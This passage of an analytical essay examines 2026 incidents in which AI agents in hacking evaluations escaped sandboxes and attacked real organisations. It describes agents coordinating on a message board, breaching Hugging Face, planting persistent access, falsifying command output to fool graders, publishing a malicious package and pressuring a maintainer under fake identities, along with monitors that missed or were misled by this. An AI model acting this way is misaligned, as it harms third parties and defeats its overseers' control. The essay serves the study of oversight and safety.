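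Agents usually have to discover that a task is impossible. Suppose 35% of the tasks in a test are impossible and each attempt at a possible task has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt then has a 6.5% chance of success. After 20 failures, the agent should suspect that its task is impossible, and the next attempt's chance of success has dropped to about 1.8%, slightly below the outside route's 2%. A more persistent agent is therefore more likely to reach the point where leaving the permitted area looks worthwhile.

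Training can produce the same preference in a system that never makes this calculation. Let *x* be the share of attempts in which a model takes the outside route, and suppose one adjustable number θ controls it through *x* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). If the two routes earn *r*<sub>out</sub> and *r*<sub>in</sub> on average, expected reward changes with θ at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(*r*<sub>out</sub> − *r*<sub>in</sub>).

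Reinforcement learning adjusts θ in the direction that raises reward. On a blocked task *r*<sub>in</sub> is zero, so any positive *r*<sub>out</sub> makes the outside route more frequent. The increase is slow at first, because the model has to try the route before training can reward it. The increase is about 25 times faster when *x* is 50% than when *x* is 1%, so the outside route can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common.

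### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began in ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must develop a working attack that retrieves a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' conduct. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that was also involved. OpenAI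 had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and the test lacked the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they all installed software from the same package service inside OpenAI's network. Agents in training had begun leaving notes there in May. One of them needed a protein database file that it could not reach, and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and replied, which turned the service into a message board. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service in early July after heavy use brought it down, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages.

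On 8 July an agent working on an ExploitGym task concluded that its assigned bug could not yield the flag, because the program discarded the bug's output. It noticed that it could create folders in the package service and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it used one to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

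Within hours the agents had also worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. They did not trust this shortcut because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic grader would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, but OpenAI's version of the test did not have one, and they would have passed by submitting the flags.

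The agents divided this work into large projects. Some built easier versions of their target programs and tried to get the test to load them. Others studied how the grader worked or developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments.

The agents' search for information about the grader led them to attack Hugging Face, which they thought might host records of earlier test runs or private data about the benchmark. On 9 July they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the message board. On 11 July agents began reading files on Hugging Face's production servers and then running their own commands there.

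According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access to several clusters of linked machines. About 700 agents took part. A large share stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network until 19 July and gained administrator control of a research cluster there.

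### Evidence that blocked tasks were a cause

OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even if the agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

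This is the best evidence for the blocked-task explanation, because a general drive to gain access should affect agents with solvable tasks too. But an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be completed with the intended vulnerability, compared with OpenAI's 22%. Their estimate may be higher because models had obtained some correct flags by other means. Agents with hard tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to come across the message board. To separate the effect of a blocked task from that of a long run, OpenAI would have to give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks, with the same time limit.

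OpenAI also reported that an agent could become more likely to take part in the message board and the attack as it used more reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while it thinks. The calculation about repeated failures predicts this, but it is weaker evidence than the imbalance between tasks, because an agent that works longer has more opportunities to do anything, including to act on a general drive.

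OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular time in its "updated" field, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer, and was also rewarded.

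Some of the research agents had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and an unintended route to the internet were available, so they could have learned that such things existed and were useful. OpenAI did not repeat the training without the faulty tasks, so nobody knows how much of the rise in probing those tasks caused.

Persistence seems to have mattered in addition to the obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model, trained to work for very long periods, that had to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's public instructions, which asked participants to submit results on GitHub. The sandbox blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its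 results. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up.

This episode complicates the blocked-task explanation. The model was permitted to report its results through Slack, which was available. Only an extra step that OpenAI had told it not to take was blocked. The comparison with earlier models also shows that an agent facing an obstacle breaks out only if it persists and can find a way around it.

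In a coding evaluation in August 2026, an agent searched for another connection because the proxy server that should have relayed its connection was missing. The probing in the 2024 run also began when something the agent needed was missing.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack on Hugging Face. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

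| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the grader and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. In its technical report, OpenAI put more emphasis on solutions, writing that the agents looked to cheat by finding them online. Both accounts support the view that the agents were trying to pass the test. The interest in shared infrastructure and credentials fits instrumental convergence better, since these are useful for many purposes. But most of the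 agents interested in them must also have been interested in the grader, because all but three of the 100 agents mentioned it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors and expected that others remained. They also could not rule out that the model had misled them, and they did not check the classification of motives closely. They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that comes only from OpenAI.

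### What the agents did with their access

The agents of 2026 did much more than o1-preview, which in 2024 used its control over the host to read one flag and, as far as OpenAI reported, did nothing else with it.

| Conduct | 2024 run | July 2026 | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing after finding the flag | No | Yes, for days | Blocked task, because the agents thought the flag would not be accepted |
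| Keeping access for later | None reported | New administrator accounts, and a program that fetched further commands | Instrumental convergence |
| Sharing credentials | None reported | Posted them for agents with other tasks | Instrumental convergence, in part |
| Deceiving graders | None reported | Falsified the output of commands | Blocked task |
| Preserving oneself | None reported | Some agents risked or ended their own runs | Neither, and it counts against a simple survival drive |

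o1-preview may have stopped only because it had what it needed. If it had suspected that a grader would reject its flag, it might have gone on. The agents of 2026 had flags but doubted that they were enough, much like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which cannot be sure that it has finished. They also had much larger budgets than o1-preview, and some ran for days. So the contrast does not show that the later models had acquired a taste for power that the earlier one lacked.

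The agents' efforts to keep access are harder to explain by the blocked task alone, because an agent that wants one file has little use for lasting control. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a program that checked every few seconds for new commands. In OpenAI's network, agents running another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. An agent would have good reason to keep access if it didn't yet know what it would need.

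According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom described, except that the resources went to the group. Training may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate when they had a tool for it, and it believes the habit spread to situations without one.

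The message board also changed the calculation for later agents. The first agent to look for a way into Hugging Face had to put much effort into an uncertain plan. Once it had posted a working method, others could use it with almost no effort, so *c*<sub>out</sub> fell and *p*<sub>out</sub> rose for all of them. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some could do so without a strong drive of their own, simply by following the others.

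Agents aimed most of their attempts at deception at the automatic grader. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had passed off one command as another or otherwise falsified a command's output. All of these were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the graders and monitors use different records. Agents also gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes on Hugging Face, but the investigators rarely found signs that an agent meant to deceive people.

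Omohundro expected advanced systems to avoid fooling their own measures of success, because a fake score does not advance the real goal. The agents' behaviour contradicts this prediction if their goal was to exploit the programs, but is consistent with it if their goal was to pass the test, because a successful deception would then have achieved that goal. Training that rewards results could easily produce the goal of passing the test.

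The clearest mismatch with the classic list of drives is survival. Agents with little of their budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might teach the others something about the grader. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen the flag by a forbidden route and believed the grader would disqualify it for that, which would leave it no reward to lose by ending its run. Bostrom's remark about software that can duplicate itself also makes the sacrifice less surprising, though the agents were helping agents with different tasks as well as their own duplicates.

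Other tests have found behaviour closer to self-preservation. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), a collection of examples of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, cites a test in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. However, the shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing its remaining mathematics problems. It may therefore have resisted because surviving helps with many goals, or simply because the shutdown blocked its task.

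### Are the explanations rivals?

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that the blocked-task formula is an example of the thesis. An agent that gathers credentials because its target is broken is acquiring resources to serve another goal, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom described. On this view, the blocked task explains when the agent starts to look elsewhere, and instrumental convergence explains why it looks for access and credentials. Training explains why it keeps looking when earlier models would have stopped.

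This reply is largely right, and the range of tasks supports it. OpenAI's agents probed their surroundings when they needed a protein file, a timestamp, a place to submit results or a flag. The 1,200 agents on the message board are weaker support than 1,200 separate cases would be, because they were all trying to pass the same benchmark. The goals in the other cases vary more, but one company trained all the models involved, so a shared habit could also be the cause.

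The two explanations predict different behaviour from agents whose tasks work properly. If agents probe only when a task is blocked, these agents should stay within their permitted environment. But if access is useful for almost any goal, at least some of them should gather it in case they need it later. A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 comes close to this situation. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while looking for a flag in a simulated network, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside internet services. The institute judged that the task did not require these actions. This favours the general explanation, but only moderately, since the model was still looking for a way into the network and may have thought its permitted options were poor.

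There is also evidence that the tendency is easy to suppress. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software. Such a large effect would be surprising if the behaviour came from a deep and fixed drive. It is still compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive, because an instruction to stay within bounds is one way to counteract a drive explicitly.

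OpenAI's planned remedy may help to separate the explanations. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earns a reward *S*, an agent with a closed permitted route should leave the permitted area only when

*p*<sub>out</sub>*R* − *c*<sub>out</sub> > *S*.

In the earlier example the outside route was worth 1, so even a small reward for stopping would make it unattractive. A small reward would not deter an agent that had learned an easy and reliable way out, for which *p*<sub>out</sub> is close to one. Nor would it directly affect an agent that gathers access while its task is going well. If such agents keep probing after the broken tasks are gone, that would be much better evidence for a general drive than anything in the July incident.

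## What the agents believed and what their supervisors noticed

An agent that looks for another way to reach its goal may leave its sandbox without knowing it. In the older writing on AI boxing, the agent usually knows that it is trying to escape. Vinge's prisoner works towards its own release, and Turchin's treacherous systems hide their intentions. In these accounts, the guards watch the machine closely, and the main danger is that it deceives them.

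The incidents of 2026 match neither part of this description well. Some agents wrote that they were in a simulation while they were attacking real companies, and in most cases the people responsible for the agents found out days or months later.

### Three models that reached real companies

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Claude had attacked the same company in four of the six, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The rate is a poor measure of how readily the models misbehave, because most runs probably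 gave them little reason to look beyond their target.

All three incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed. The models ran without the usual filters against hacking, but they had their normal safety training, unlike o1-preview in the 2024 run.

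Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It spent most of its time on the intended target without finding the flag, then searched more widely and came across the real company's website. In four runs it extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer data. Anthropic later added that the model also deleted a user's account in the most aggressive of these runs.

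Claude Mythos 5 read in the fictional company's documents that its staff would install a certain software package. Nobody had registered a package of that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to find money for a phone number before finding a free email provider that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

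The third model was an internal research model. Its target machine had a 24-hour limit and shut down during the run, so the model searched for it. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook the machines near its target for other contestants' machines, and broke into one company's application.

Each model came across signs that its targets were real, and each responded differently.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | Response to signs that the target was real | How the attack ended |
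|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Carried on | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Explained the signs away | The session ran out of time |
| Research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, and later a real company | Ran tests and misread them, then recognised a company's name | The model stopped by itself |

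Mythos 5 came close to the right conclusion early on, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Chalmers worried that an AI in a simulated world would learn about the world outside. Mythos 5 and the research model instead mistook the outside world for part of the simulation. This mistake can be more dangerous, because a system that can reach real companies and thinks they are simulated may attack them without hesitation, while a system in a sealed simulation cannot hurt anyone, whatever it believes.

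### Testing what the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure comes from the model's own tendencies. Anthropic argued that its prompt had given the models a false belief, that the models had pursued only the flag, and that the newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

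In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this judgement. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. By then its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw.

When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence from the run by itself, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the real internet but seldom did so while working on the task.

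This comparison does not prove bad faith, because the prompt had given Mythos 5 a reason to expect a simulation. Similarly, an extra on a film set will assume that a passing police car belongs to the film, while someone shown only a photograph of the car will not.

A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added clearer evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without the new evidence. If it had set aside its scruples because it believed it was in a simulation, doubting that belief should have made it more careful.

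Certainty did affect the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

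Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers presented their question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). This is closer to the older picture of a machine that hides what it thinks, but Anthropic described the effect as small. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity also gave only weak evidence that those beliefs differed from its statements.

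The research model considered the question more carefully, but it too leaned towards the answer that let it continue. It classed 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of the real internet, whereas separate copies classed 66% that way. Its decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns, so its good conduct may have been partly luck.

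In another rerun, they told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four steps of finding its target down. This supports the view that blocked tasks drive such behaviour, and suggests that the model was not seeking internet access for its own sake.

When the researchers asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said, wrongly, that it had permission to enter the company's system. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate at which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero.

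Knowing about the boundary therefore involves both a belief about whether the target is real and a belief about whether the agent is allowed to touch it. There was little reason to separate these beliefs in the older texts, because an imagined AI that knows it is confined also knows it is meant to stay inside.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic added in September, least resembles the classic story of a machine plotting to escape, because the agent tried eight times to end the test. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also looked for other ways to the target, found the open connection, broke into a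 machine belonging to an unrelated organisation and read one person's private information. It never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning, but it described the attacks as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

The strongest evidence against Anthropic's July judgement comes from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nine of that model's 43 runs contained such an action, compared with one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

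In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

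This case looks most like Yudkowsky's game of all the 2026 cases, because a machine tried to talk a person into opening something. But the maintainer was guarding a software project, and the agent already had the internet access that the boxed machine in the game is trying to get. The agent also set out to deceive strangers, whereas the older texts predicted that a boxed machine would deceive its supervisors.

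A false statement about internet access can't explain this conduct, and a blocked task explains only some of it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, according to AISI, the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and said its evidence so far was mixed.

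In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases from less dramatic settings. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

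*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a case that involved no hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

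Anthropic rated these cases as much less severe than the earlier ones and found minimal effects on the outside world. They are still evidence against the July judgement, because a fee or a limit in a tool marks a boundary, and a model that works around one has at least encountered it. In the July cases, the prompt had described the boundary incorrectly.

The Institute for Security and Technology judged the July incidents more harshly, calling them a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition in which a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. That is a fair description of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but less fair to the research model, which eventually acted on its own warning.

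Anthropic's original view still has some merit. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintained in September, and clear instructions about scope would probably have prevented some of them. But fixing one setting does not change how a model behaves when another fails. To study that behavior, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

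These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, the configuration can't easily explain such a large difference between models in similar exercises. The July judgement correctly identified the fault that was easiest to repair but excused the models too readily.

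### What a tripwire has to do

Earlier writers on AI boxing expected tripwires to catch a system that misbehaved, but they stressed that a capable system might find and avoid them.

In 2026 the agents set off several alarms without apparently trying to avoid them. A tripwire is useful only if three things go right, however:

P(stopped in time) = P(alarm) × P(staff treat it as serious, given the alarm) × P(the stop works, given both).

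If each of the three factors has a probability of 90%, the agent is stopped in time only about 73% of the time. The worry in the literature that a system might avoid tripwires concerns the first factor. The incidents of 2026 include failures of all three.

The second factor is especially weak in a hacking test, because the agent is supposed to do the things a tripwire normally detects. Anthropic ran its standard filters over the actions in the first three incidents, and every filter flagged more than 40% of the steps, including many from before the models had reached the internet. The company does not use these filters in hacking tests, where they would constantly raise alarms.

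Even a much better alarm would give so many false warnings that people would tire of checking them. Suppose that one run in 1,000 goes out of bounds, and that an alarm catches every such run but also goes off in 5% of ordinary runs. Only about one alarm in 50 is genuine, and people who have dismissed the previous 49 may well dismiss that one too. In August, Anthropic reported a similar problem in its own training. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

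### When the supervisors found out

The table gives the published dates for the main incidents.

| Incident | Activity began | First alarm or sighting | Recognised or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, notes between agents in training | May | 26 May, by an internal team | OpenAI traced the full extent after the July incident |
| OpenAI, takeover of the package service | 26 June | 27 June, then 5 July | Service taken offline on 5 July, tests resumed on 7 July |
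| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | None | 24 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | None | August |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July, within about an hour |
| OpenAI, internet access during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | About two and a half hours later |

OpenAI's staff learned early what the agents were doing. On 27 June a security tool reported that something was probing many machines in the research network for open services. According to OpenAI, the responders traced this to the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

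On 5 July, after heavy traffic had brought the package service down, another alert led the responders to an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. This was a competent response to a break-in, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents began passing notes again the next day.

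OpenAI did not explain why its on-call staff let the June run continue. The staff may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are bound to probe things, though this is a guess. No published evidence suggests that an agent misled them, and the agents' attempts at deception in July mostly targeted automatic graders.

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert and 55 days after an internal team had first seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. They were investigating a new alert about activity inside OpenAI's network when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.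 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed, and in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) he calls closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the workloads it considered riskiest.

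No alarm went off at Anthropic. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but wrote that it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards and that tests in other companies' environments were the largest gap. The two affected organisations that it could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. Once Anthropic's staff looked, they found all three incidents within a day. The evidence for the earliest had been in the company's records since April.

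That first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of records. Anthropic found the incident while preparing documents for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else of similar severity.

In August, Meta disclosed a similar mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026): a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. In all of these cases, the developer relied on a boundary that another company maintained, so each could easily assume that the other had checked it.

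The UK institute did better, though it was also partly lucky. Its general security monitoring raised an alert when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour. By then, as AISI acknowledged, the activity had been going on for three days, and monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

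OpenAI tightened its monitoring after July. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run was to stop if staff could not clear a warning in time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 20 September a model working on an information-search task connected to the outside through DNS, the name-lookup service, and used the connection to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the response. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, half the target time, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. But the automatic system that should have ended the run failed, and staff had to stop it by hand "two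 and a half hours later". A later review found earlier attempts by the same route that had raised no alarm.

This case comes closest to the arrangement the older texts recommended, with an automatic check, a person on hand and an automatic stop. The alarm worked, at least that time, but the stop was broken, so the model could keep running without outwitting anyone.

### A monitor that believed the model

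In one experiment, an agent's written reasoning did mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested how a monitor that reviews finished runs would have judged Anthropic's first three incidents. The monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

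In the older stories, a machine deceives its guard by saying things it knows to be false. Mythos 5 was writing for itself and may have half believed what it wrote, but it misled the monitor all the same. A developer who looks only for signs of scheming can therefore miss a model that has first convinced itself of something false.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem in every case. The research model's monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and its actions alone did not look suspicious enough. A monitor therefore has to read the reasoning without relying on it. The older proposals help little here because they mostly concerned machines whose reasoning nobody could read.

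### The guard who has not noticed

Of the five links, the older texts were most wrong about detection. They were also often wrong about knowledge of the boundary, since they imagined a machine that understands its confinement. But that mistake mostly leads designers to err on the side of caution, because a sandbox built to hold a machine that plans its escape should also hold one that wanders out by accident. Assuming that somebody is watching makes designers less cautious, because they count on a protection that may not be there.

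Some authors did consider inattention. Babcock and colleagues mentioned connections that developers create by accident, Amodei and colleagues warned that reward hacking could go unnoticed inside a larger system, and in Branwen's story nobody is at work when the machine gets out. These remarks remained marginal, and the scenes that people remember and argue about, above all the AI-box game, begin with an attentive gatekeeper who knows the AI is confined and has to decide whether to release it.

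Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular faced that decision, because they did not know the agents could get out of the sandbox. On 27 June, someone at OpenAI faced a similar decision and let the run continue. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not try to persuade them.

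## Whether the matches count as predictions

The older texts were wrong about how closely anyone would be watching, but some of them fit other parts of the 2024 run well. All of them were published before the run, but readers picked out the matching passages after they knew what the model had done, so it is unclear how much credit the texts deserve.

### Why it might matter which came first

A theorist accommodates a fact by building a theory to fit it, and predicts the fact if the theory comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name predictivism for the view that a predicted fact supports a theory more strongly than an accommodated one. William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not do so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such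 successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later explained that predictivism looks so plausible because anyone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. That reason supplies the extra support, so a mere guess gains none by being made before the data are seen.

Karl Popper wanted confirmations to count only if they came from "risky predictions", where people without the theory would have expected a different outcome. He thought that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis took no such risk, because their followers could adjust them to explain anything. He believed that a successful prediction means only that the theory has survived a test it might have failed, and does not make the theory more probable.

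John Worrall considers the dates irrelevant and asks only whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory. A theory's core often leaves some values open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment, and the completed theory will then fit the fringes. But this fit does not support the idea that light is a wave, because the physicist used the fringes to get the wavelength. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Patrick Maher's well-known defence of time order is really a less well formulated version of this view.

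Worrall's distinction applies to the writing on AI escape. Its core claim is that a system with a goal will use whatever access helps it reach that goal. This writing mostly left open what the goal, the opening and the trigger would be. In the 2024 run, the goal was a flag, the opening was a Docker interface and the trigger was a target that was down. Someone who now says the theory predicted that a model would use an exposed interface when its target was down has taken those details from the run.

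Maher's own argument uses coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so that person probably has a reliable method. By this standard, a forecaster needs a record of many checkable predictions, and the AI boxing literature contains few.

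Peter Lipton defended predictivism on different grounds, arguing that people who have to explain a known fact may stretch their theory to fit it without noticing. Nobody could have adjusted a 2016 paper to fit a 2024 run, but a reader can still interpret the paper's wording loosely enough to make it fit.

Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers disagree considerably on this question, and that some think prediction matters because it is useful. Usefulness is a sensible standard for a safety warning, since a passage that people recognise as relevant only after an incident has not helped anyone close an interface.

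### The older texts, link by link

The table applies the four grades to each link separately. The grades given earlier to the container papers and other warnings measured how specific a passage was, whether or not it fitted. Here a text earns a grade only for what it got right about the 2024 run:

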